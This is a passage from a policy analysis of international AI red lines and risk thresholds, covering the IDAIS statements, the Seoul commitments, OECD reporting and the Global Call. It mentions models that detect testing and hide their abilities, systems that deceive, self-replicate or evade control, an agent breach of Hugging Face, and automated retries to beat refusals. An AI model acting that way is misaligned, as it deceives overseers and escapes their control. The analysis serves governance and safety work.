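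How far below the red line a threshold must be depends on how much tests underestimate a model and how quickly models improve. As a hypothetical example, suppose a simulated company network takes 20 steps to break into, and a regulator draws the red line at completing all 20 unaided. Testers often underestimate a model because better prompts or tools would get more out of it. If they typically miss three steps this way, and models gain another two between rounds of tests, a model that scores 15 today could reach 20 before anyone tests it again. The threshold could therefore be no higher than 15, and it would have to be lower if progress sped up. The Venice signatories gave no figures of this kind, for cyberattacks or anything else.

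The scheme suits cyberattacks and weapons better than it suits power seeking. A model that can do half of a cyberattack is plausibly on its way to doing all of it, but no level of skill shows that a model is about to start seeking power. A regulator could track the skills that would make power seeking possible, such as long-term planning, but useful AI agents need the same skills. A warning threshold based on them would be triggered by nearly every good agent and would soon be uninformative.

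The Venice scheme also partly answers whether safeguards count. Its signatories wanted governments to be able to check whether the "mitigations specified in their safety case are in place", so a developer's safety case can evidently rely on mitigations. This is hard to reconcile with red lines that prohibit an ability. Suppose a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, but its developer lets only vetted security teams use it and monitors what they do. The developer might have a good safety case under the Venice scheme, but on a strict reading of the Beijing statement, the model should not exist.

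The two versions of the statement set different standards for a safety case. In the version printed by Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the developer must show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". In the version archived from the official source, the developer needs a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The archived version is stricter about the form of the argument because it requires numbers and specifies who must be convinced. Neither version defines how low a probability or how high a confidence is enough. The funding target for independent safety research is a third of AI research and development in the version Gardels printed, and "a significant fraction" in the archived one.

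The Venice signatories thought some dangers might arise without warning, so they also proposed emergency agreements between governments, covering model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans.

### The yellow line

The idea of a warning level below a red line predates the Venice statement. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had suggested yellow warning lines and red lines for AI at a conference in Shanghai that July, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) described a "Yellow Line" in terms very close to those of the Venice statement, with basic testing below the line and more rigorous assurance above it. Two researchers from Zhou's laboratory had signed the Venice statement, so this similarity is not independent support for the Venice design.

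The laboratory then tried to put the idea into practice. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, that has red lines and early-warning indicators for seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

A companion report tested 18 models against the framework's thresholds. The framework covers most of the red lines on the Beijing list and adds persuasion and collusion. Power seeking is the only Beijing red line without its own area, perhaps because it is hard to assign a capability level to it.

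### From Shanghai to London

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. Earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI reports that the signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, a commitment to verifiable global red lines, and investment in systems that are safe by design.

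IDAIS describes the Shanghai red lines as limits on "actions AI must never take", whereas most of the Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do. Russell had already made a similar shift from capability to behaviour that March. In the World Economic Forum article, he and his co-authors wrote that AI systems must not autonomously copy themselves, while the Beijing signatories had written that no system should be able to.

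Red lines on behaviour are attractive as models improve, because useful abilities such as writing software overlap with dangerous ones, and a rule against an ability may prohibit a harmless model. But a limit on behaviour gives less warning. When a system breaks it, the prohibited act has already happened, either in testing or, worse, in the real world. A regulator who relied on such limits would still want warnings based on ability, and would also have to watch for small or failed attempts.

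The fifth IDAIS dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, includes the full English text of its statement. The signatories predicted that people outside government with minimal capacity would gain access to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged.

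The London signatories proposed that governments and developers jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". During the delay, developers would give vetted defenders early access so that they could fix the weaknesses the model finds. The signatories considered delay especially important for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release. This also makes it hard to carry out the Oxford idea of terminating every copy of a system that crosses a red line.

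For biology, the signatories wanted tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Authorities would get early access to models that might help someone make a pathogen, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

The London statement, IDAIS's most recent, does not use the phrase "red line". The signatories in Beijing in 2024 wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack autonomously. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. They did not say whether this crossed the Beijing line, and no institution was responsible for deciding. They proposed identifying such models, temporarily withholding them, and controlling who uses them. These are ordinary thresholds with safeguards attached,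 much closer to what companies already have than to the 2024 prohibitions. The change probably made the proposals easier for governments to adopt, but it also left regulators without guidance on when a cyber-capable model should never be released.

### How the scientists reach agreement

IDAIS meetings are small and invitation-only, and each ends in a signed statement. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day discussing technical risks and possible regulation, and agreed on the red lines. On the second day they presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account.

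At the Venice meeting, too, participants developed the statement in the first half, and policy experts, including former heads of state, then joined to hear it (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). In Shanghai, the scientists again took their text to Chinese officials and technology executives.

Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He credits those conferences with helping to bring about several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests. The comparison is encouraging about dialogue between scientists as a method, but less so about the AI red lines themselves. A nuclear explosion is unambiguous and other countries can often detect it from far away, but nobody can detect an "undue"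 increase in influence that way. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons they were negotiating over, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

The IDAIS signatories had to agree on a single text, whereas the OECD's survey respondents never had to choose between conflicting qualities. As a result, the signatories produced a scheme that a government could try to build. But the OECD's figures show where experts disagreed. Because a signature records only acceptance, an outsider can't tell which of the Beijing signatories wanted a stricter text, or whether "unduly" was a compromise.

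The choice of participants matters even more. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, Silicon UK reported. The agreement is remarkable given the political distance between China and the West, but less so because the organisers invited people to a meeting about extreme risks. The AI researchers interviewed about automated AI research were split on red lines, and one former employee of a frontier laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

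In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The letter shows that concern extends well beyond the few dozen people who attend IDAIS meetings, but the signatures still can't show how many researchers agree with LeCun.

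The dialogues represent Chinese opinion better than the OECD survey, which recorded almost none of it. About half of the people on the Beijing list came from Chinese institutions and companies, including the head of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. IDAIS lists none of the signatories of the first four statements as employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so several of the companies that the red lines would constrain most had no evident part in drafting them.

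### The same people in several places

Several people besides Russell, who helps to lead both IDAIS and the OECD's expert group, link the dialogues to the other bodies. Karine Perset of the OECD signed the Oxford statement, which called for red lines and mandatory registration, and later co-wrote the OECD survey. CHAI lists her without a title, so her signature does not commit the OECD. Robert Trager, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the OECD survey and co-hosted the London dialogue. Hinton, Bengio and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, all signed in Venice and then joined the Global Call, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* shows.

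Because of this overlap, the OECD survey, the IDAIS statements and the Global Call are not three separate findings in favour of red lines. None of this is improper, and experts in a small field are bound to meet often. The overlap is also relevant to a gap in the survey, which never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. At least one of its authors had publicly endorsed red lines before she helped write the questionnaire.

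Three Chinese scientists who have signed IDAIS statements, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes elsewhere, and a Chinese official has said that it began "with the support of the government", Concordia AI reports. These posts make Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that China has drawn on the statements in making policy more believable, but they are evidence only that the signatories have access to the government, not of what effect that access has had.

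### The Singapore Consensus

Many of the same scientists also work on the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research that grew out of meetings hosted by Singapore. The first edition, in 2025, reflected the views of over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The second followed a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Eight of the 14 members of its steering committee have signed at least one IDAIS statement, including all four of IDAIS's founders. The contributors are a broader group that includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, all taking part in a personal capacity.

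Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". It treats thresholds as an open research problem. For biological and chemical weapons, its priorities include "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" and studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. A regulator would need both to define "substantially" in the Beijing red line on weapons, but more than two years after the Beijing meeting, they were still listed as work to be done.

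The Singapore document counts model abilities and behaviours that undermine human control among the early warnings of more serious loss-of-control scenarios, and says they are already a major obstacle to safety testing. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then hide what they can do. The document therefore calls for evaluations that still work on such models. Beijing's red line on deception addresses the same problem. Developers also use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to check the overseer as well as the model.

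Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and more accountability if they are to use them.

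## The summits and the OECD reporting framework: developers set thresholds and disclose them

The IDAIS scientists wanted developers to convince a regulator before going ahead. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments and companies chose a lighter arrangement, in which each developer sets its own thresholds and publicly discloses how it applies them. One practical advantage is that developers have the models, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them. Another is that they can revise a company policy much faster than 27 governments can revise an agreement.

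### Two promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The frameworks would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that could not keep risks below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

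The signatories could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. They had to explain how they chose it and give examples of situations they would consider intolerable. They also agreed to monitor how close a model was to breaching a threshold. This is the nearest the commitments come to an early warning, but a company had no specific duty to act when its model came close. Home governments would contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate", and the signatories did not say who would decide whether a model had breached one.

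The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Their stated "ambition" was to develop "proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, which did not require them to adopt any thresholds.

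The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help people outside government obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without approval. Both resemble red lines that the IDAIS scientists had drawn in Beijing two months earlier. The Beijing list also included cyberattacks, which were not among the ministers' examples.

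MLex (2024) reported that China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement. Zhipu therefore signed the companies' commitments without a matching promise from its government.

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds "where risks become severe". If the countries had agreed, for example, that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, every company would have known when it needed strong safeguards and would have had to decide only how much risk to accept with those safeguards in place. Without a threshold from the countries, each company decides both when it needs strong safeguards and how much of the remaining risk to accept.

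Neither Seoul text contains red lines in the IDAIS sense, although Computer Weekly reported in its headline that the countries would "set red lines". Under both texts, a risk at these thresholds is unacceptable only without adequate safeguards, and under the commitments the company decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

### The Paris session

Around the time of the Paris summit, the OECD and the UK's AI institute held a session on thresholds. Robert Trager of Oxford moderated both of its panels, according to the OECD's programme.

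The first panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?" Its speakers were Jan Brauner of the EU AI Office, Chris Meserole of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, Malcolm Murray of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, and specialists in nuclear and aviation safety. The second panel was about setting thresholds in practice. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and Maeve Ryan of Meta spoke for companies that had set thresholds, alongside Jade Leung of the UK institute and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence.

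The speakers agreed mostly on method. According to the organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants considered a threshold useful when someone can assess a system against it. They noted that governments and other outsiders can also test capabilities. They wanted several types of evaluation, including studies with human participants, which can reveal new risks as well as track known ones. They also said that stating a threshold as a number can hide the value judgement behind it.

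Some participants warned against applying one standard to every danger, since there is much more evidence about cybercrime than about AI systems acting on their own. Others worried about groupthink, because developers had mostly settled on the same few risks.

Several speakers raised the problem of translating a limit on risk into a limit on capability. For example, a company might tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. To apply this limit, the company has to work out which score on a biology test corresponds to that level of risk. The answer depends on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would get past the filters, so two companies with the same tolerance for risk could easily choose different scores.

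The session produced no specific threshold. It also did not settle how AI specialists should work with experts from other fields, or what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then, but the organisers wrote afterwards that the discussions in Paris had "started this urgent process".

### What became of the shared thresholds

*AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), called for interim thresholds expressed in words. Examples were a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code, combined with an upper limit on training compute. Experts could later turn these into measurable benchmarks. CFG pointed out that regulators of radiation and food safety also rely on expert consensus where experimental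 data are scarce.

Governments do not appear to have adopted these or any other shared thresholds, in Paris or since. The OECD's event at the next summit, in India in February 2026, was about voluntary disclosure, according to its page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect and its partners were still urging governments to open negotiations on international thresholds, which is the clearest sign that the promise had lapsed.

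One likely reason is that nobody was responsible for delivering the proposals. The Seoul ministers named no body to draft them, and the British government that had co-hosted the summit lost office that July. Some thresholds have legal force, such as the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, but the countries that signed in Seoul did not agree on them together.

### A threshold written by its developer

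The companies delivered more than the governments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by the evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, eight of which were among the original 16 signatories in Seoul. Other signatories had published frameworks without such thresholds. Cohere's, for instance, concentrates on risks in particular areas of use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies' safety practices, found no public framework for three of the companies it covered.

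Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, where this would help safety, if it assesses that a model has reached one of these levels and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes this commitment.

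Suppose a DeepMind model might have reached a critical level for biological weapons. The company would go through several steps:

1. It tests the model and decides whether the model has reached the level.
2. It decides whether its safeguards deal with the risk. If it thinks they do, the risk is no longer "unmitigated" and the promise does not apply.
3. If the safeguards fall short, it decides whether the remaining risk to the public is material.
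4. If it is, the company decides what information is relevant and which authorities should have it.

Under this promise, a government would hear about models whose safeguards DeepMind doubts, but not about models whose safeguards it wrongly trusts. The second group could be more dangerous, because the company would probably release them. The promise is still consistent with the Seoul commitments.

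xAI, another signatory, defines catastrophic misuse by the expected number of deaths and amount of economic damage, as the Future of Life Institute reports. It does not describe a formal process for identifying risks. The Seoul commitments allow thresholds based on harm as well as on capability, but an outsider can't easily tell which company has the stricter limit. To compare them, someone would have to estimate how many deaths to expect from a model at DeepMind's critical level.

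### How the HAIP Reporting Framework works

Governments have done more to promote disclosure than to agree on thresholds. Their main international tool for this is the HAIP Reporting Framework, named after the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in May 2023. That December, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI.

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, the same day as the thresholds session in Paris.

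The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions under seven themes. The table gives examples from the framework.

| Theme | Examples of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks"; how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development |
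| Risk management and information security | How test results affect its response to risks; how it limits access to model weights |
| Transparency reporting | Whether it publishes documents on a system's capabilities and limitations, and whether these include test results |
| Organisational governance and incident management | Whether it documents its response to incidents; whether it shares information about them publicly |
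| Content authentication and provenance | How users can recognise AI systems and AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | What safety research it supports |
| Advancing human and global interests | How it supports digital literacy and projects with social benefits |

Twenty-five organisations published reports in 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but the other 11 original signatories of the Seoul commitments did not. No Chinese company is on the list. A preparatory school in South Korea is included because the scheme is also open to organisations that only use advanced AI.

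The OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form intended to attract smaller firms. The new version keeps the seven themes but changes some questions, and it combines tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch. Its list of pledges included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Anthropic or Google.

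The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* notes that thirty-one reports arrived between June and September. Reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will contribute to a fuller analysis.

The OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the organisation follows the code. An organisation can lose its listing if its conduct contradicts its report, but the OECD does not look for contradictions, so somebody else would usually have to find them.

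### What companies disclose about thresholds, tests and incidents

None of the 39 questions in the first version mentions thresholds. The closest is about "unreasonable risks", and a company can answer it by listing types of risk without giving the level at which any of them becomes unreasonable. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, found that developers took diverse approaches to identifying and evaluating risk. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused on specific risks, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

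Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. They found that some developers of large general-purpose models relied heavily on their own published documents, such as safety frameworks, and stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. Others mainly supplied links. A reader may therefore find a company's thresholds only on a separate page, which the company can change at any time.

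The reports also rarely give error rates or benchmark scores that would show how well safety measures work, even though many describe testing programmes. Most do not clearly separate practices already in place from pilots and plans. This matters for thresholds because a company that plans to test for dangerous capabilities can look much like one that already does. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation does something rather than how.

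Version 2.0 has produced some figures that are easier to compare. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported by September build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described risk assessments that cover the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. A threshold based on tests of the model alone could be misleading for an agent, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it has passwords and a network connection.

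The first questionnaire asked whether and how an organisation shares information about incidents, but did not ask for a list of them or set a deadline for reporting them. Organisations report once a year, which is too slow to alert anyone to a model that has just escaped a test environment.

### The case for disclosure and the main objection

Supporters of the Seoul commitments valued their flexibility. According to the UK government, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised them for leaving room for change, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches "alongside the science". Flexibility also makes it easier for different kinds of organisation to take part in HAIP, since a telecoms company and a model developer can use the same questionnaire even though their risks have little in common.

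Disclosure can also help companies learn from one another. Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists who signed IDAIS statements, wanted companies to share their experience of assessing risk so that others would not repeat their mistakes. Bogen and colleagues say that writing a report can help an organisation find gaps in its own procedures and settle who is responsible for what. This benefit does not depend on outsiders reading the report.

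HAIP also aims to make companies' practices comparable, but its flexibility makes this harder. The reports that Bogen and colleagues studied ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across a whole company, one concentrated on particular models and ten did both. Organisations interviewed by researchers at the University of Tokyo objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Companies that would compare badly have a reason to object. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 let readers count practices, but a cursory assessment may get the same tick as a thorough one.

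The main objection to this arrangement is that each developer chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and at each step a lenient judgment lets it release a product sooner. The experts in the OECD survey strongly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone.

Many defenders accept that self-regulation is not enough and see disclosure as a first step. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the Seoul commitments to speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

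Part of this has happened. Developers' frameworks now address many of the same dangers, and the EU has binding rules that overlap with HAIP. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, written by two people from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire relate to matters the EU's rules cover. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire. Companies can reuse evidence they have prepared for EU regulators, and HAIP makes their answers public.

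The public's ability to judge companies has improved much less, because nobody has to check what the companies write. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations say which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, and that the OECD consider minimum expectations and ask for more numbers. They also warn that demanding too much detail could drive smaller companies away. That concern is fair for a voluntary scheme, but it applies less to the few developers whose models come near a dangerous threshold, because they could easily afford to answer a longer questionnaire.

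Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record in recent incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of this and similar cases through voluntary disclosure by AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, rather than through mandatory reporting. But the investigations that followed were also voluntary, and GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

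## The campaign for a binding international agreement on red lines

A company can rewrite its own threshold or stop reporting whenever it likes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines calls on governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by treaty, and to hold every developer of advanced systems to the same limits.

### The Call and its signatories

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call on 22 September 2025, at the meeting that marked the UN's 80th anniversary. Its organisers were CeSIA, CHAI and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. In a short text, the signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of human control, among other dangers. They ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but the text doesn't name any.

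More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, rising to more than 300 people and 90 organisations by mid-2026. The individual signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, but neither company signed as an organisation. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed as an organisation under its newer name, Z.ai.

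Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want red lines, but they do not necessarily agree on which ones. The Safe AI for Children Alliance and PauseAI both signed, and they would probably draw up quite different lists. The call's website gives ten examples, ranging from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that nobody can shut down. The organisers say they are not endorsing any specific line, and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions.

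They also suggested steps leading up to the deadline. Countries would endorse some initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and define a fuller set at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, either the UN General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them. This is much less than the Call itself demands, because negotiations would only just have begun by the time it requires enforceable red lines.

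### How the organisers would build a red line

The organisers want any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, a way for auditors to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could develop auditing methods and check companies in any country.

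*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD.AI website that does not represent the OECD's views, explains how to define a red line by separating uses from behaviours. A ban on a use restricts people, such as a fraudster who directs an AI system to imitate someone's voice. A ban on a behaviour restricts how the system is designed, so a system that must never pretend to be human has to refuse even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it into doing so.

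For each red line, policymakers and experts would first describe what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable. They would then work through particular cases to shrink the grey area between them. Once little ambiguity remained, developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the line.

The organisers think this would be fairly easy for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, and harder for power seeking. For power seeking, they suggest prohibiting any action that gives a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This improves on the word "unduly" in the IDAIS statement, since a tester could compare what the system can do before and after the action. But an agent that rents extra computing power to finish a job might break the rule, and "substantially" is as vague here as it is in the IDAIS line on weapons.

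The organisers think the developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their models comply with the red lines. Developers often can't trace why a model produces a given output. The organisers also expect that a proper analysis would show the models crossing the lines, partly because the models learn by imitating people. A low error rate is not enough when attackers are looking for the errors. A model that refuses 99.99% of requests for help with a weapon still answers one in 10,000, and an attacker can automate 10,000 attempts.

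If strictly applied, red lines on behaviour could keep today's leading chatbots off the market until developers found a different way to build them. The organisers accept this, and point out that a nuclear operator has to show that the chance of failure is extremely low, even if it doesn't yet know how to design such a plant. The reasoning is consistent, but it makes it harder to persuade states to accept the treaty. The campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, yet by the organisers' own account, current models probably fail to meet them.

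### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society tried to make the red lines more specific at the seventh Athens Roundtable, which met in London on 4 December 2025. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries attended its closed session on red lines, including people from governments, civil society, the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. In facilitated groups, they named risks that nobody should ever permit, discussed whether a ban would be politically feasible and technically measurable, and looked for ways to advance it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussions, which the organisers transcribed and anonymised.

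The table gives one proposed line for each of the seven subjects, with the closest counterpart among the five IDAIS lines.

| Subject | A line that participants discussed | An obstacle they raised | Closest IDAIS line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities | It is hard to prove that a system caused a psychological harm | None |
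| Loss of control | No systems that update their own weights in real time | AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit looks arbitrary | Replication or improvement; also deception and power seeking |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No answers that help someone develop such weapons | Rivalry between major powers makes new treaties unlikely | Weapon development |
| Cyberattacks | No deployment of models able to communicate through hidden signals | None listed | Cyberattacks |
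| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a person | Governments fear the economic cost of adopting AI slowly | None |
| Autonomous weapons | No attacks on people without meaningful human control | A human may simply rubber-stamp the machine's choice | None |
| Human rights and justice | No AI that decides criminal sentences | Companies may cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision | None |

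The Future Society states that these lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" but gathered "notable support". It doesn't say how many people supported each one, so readers can't tell whether most participants backed a given line or only one group did.

Some of the lines are also easier to check than they are useful. An auditor with enough access could find out whether a model updates its own weights while running, but a company could obey a ban on this and still have AI do most of the work of designing and training its next model. Participants said that this kind of self-improvement had already begun. The line on persuasion describes the danger well but is harder to check. Participants suggested measuring persuasion by comparing people working alone, people with AI help, and AI alone, but they did not say how large a difference would be too large.

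Participants agreed more strongly on procedure, with "strong consensus" that testing by independent evaluators should be mandatory before models are deployed. Most also preferred taking gradual steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. These steps included writing red lines into government purchasing rules, regulations for particular sectors and model laws that countries can adapt. Several participants wanted international courts to apply the existing conventions on weapons of mass destruction to AI. The preference for gradual steps was awkward for an organisation that was asking governments for a treaty within 13 months, although the campaign's organisers also see a role for softer agreements.

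The Future Society adds that incidents could serve as early-warning indicators, since a series of near-misses may show that systems are approaching a red line. This would work for harms that tend to start small, such as fraud or manipulation, but much less well for a first engineered pandemic.

### What the longer list adds

Four of the seven subjects have no counterpart among the IDAIS lines. All five IDAIS lines describe what an AI system can do or does, so developers would bear most of the burden of compliance. Among the seven, the lines on courts, surveillance and autonomous weapons would also bind governments, which would have to sign the treaty.

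These lines also need a different kind of verification. Testers can check before release whether a model gives advice on nerve agents, but they cannot tell from testing a face-recognition system whether a police force will later use it to track protesters. Inspectors would have to examine the police force to find that out.

A broad list helps politically because it gives children's charities and human rights lawyers a reason to join a campaign that might otherwise interest mainly AI researchers. But each extra prohibition is also one more that some government might refuse to accept. Separate agreements could avoid this problem, and autonomous weapons already have their own forum. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials asked states to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons at a review conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call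 for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The campaign reports that the same six subjects came up independently at all of its first six workshops. These subjects match the Athens list, except that they omit infrastructure and human rights and include children's safety as a separate subject. This recurrence is modest evidence of agreement, because the campaign convened the workshops and many attendees had probably read the same proposals.

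### The statement on recursive self-improvement

A year after the launch, two of the Call's organisers named AI that improves itself as the most urgent danger. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect in asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The three groups are closely linked, as AI Safety Connect is an event series started by two co-founders of The Future Society, according to Communications of the ACM. They argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap, so a limit would allow time to deal with the other risks.

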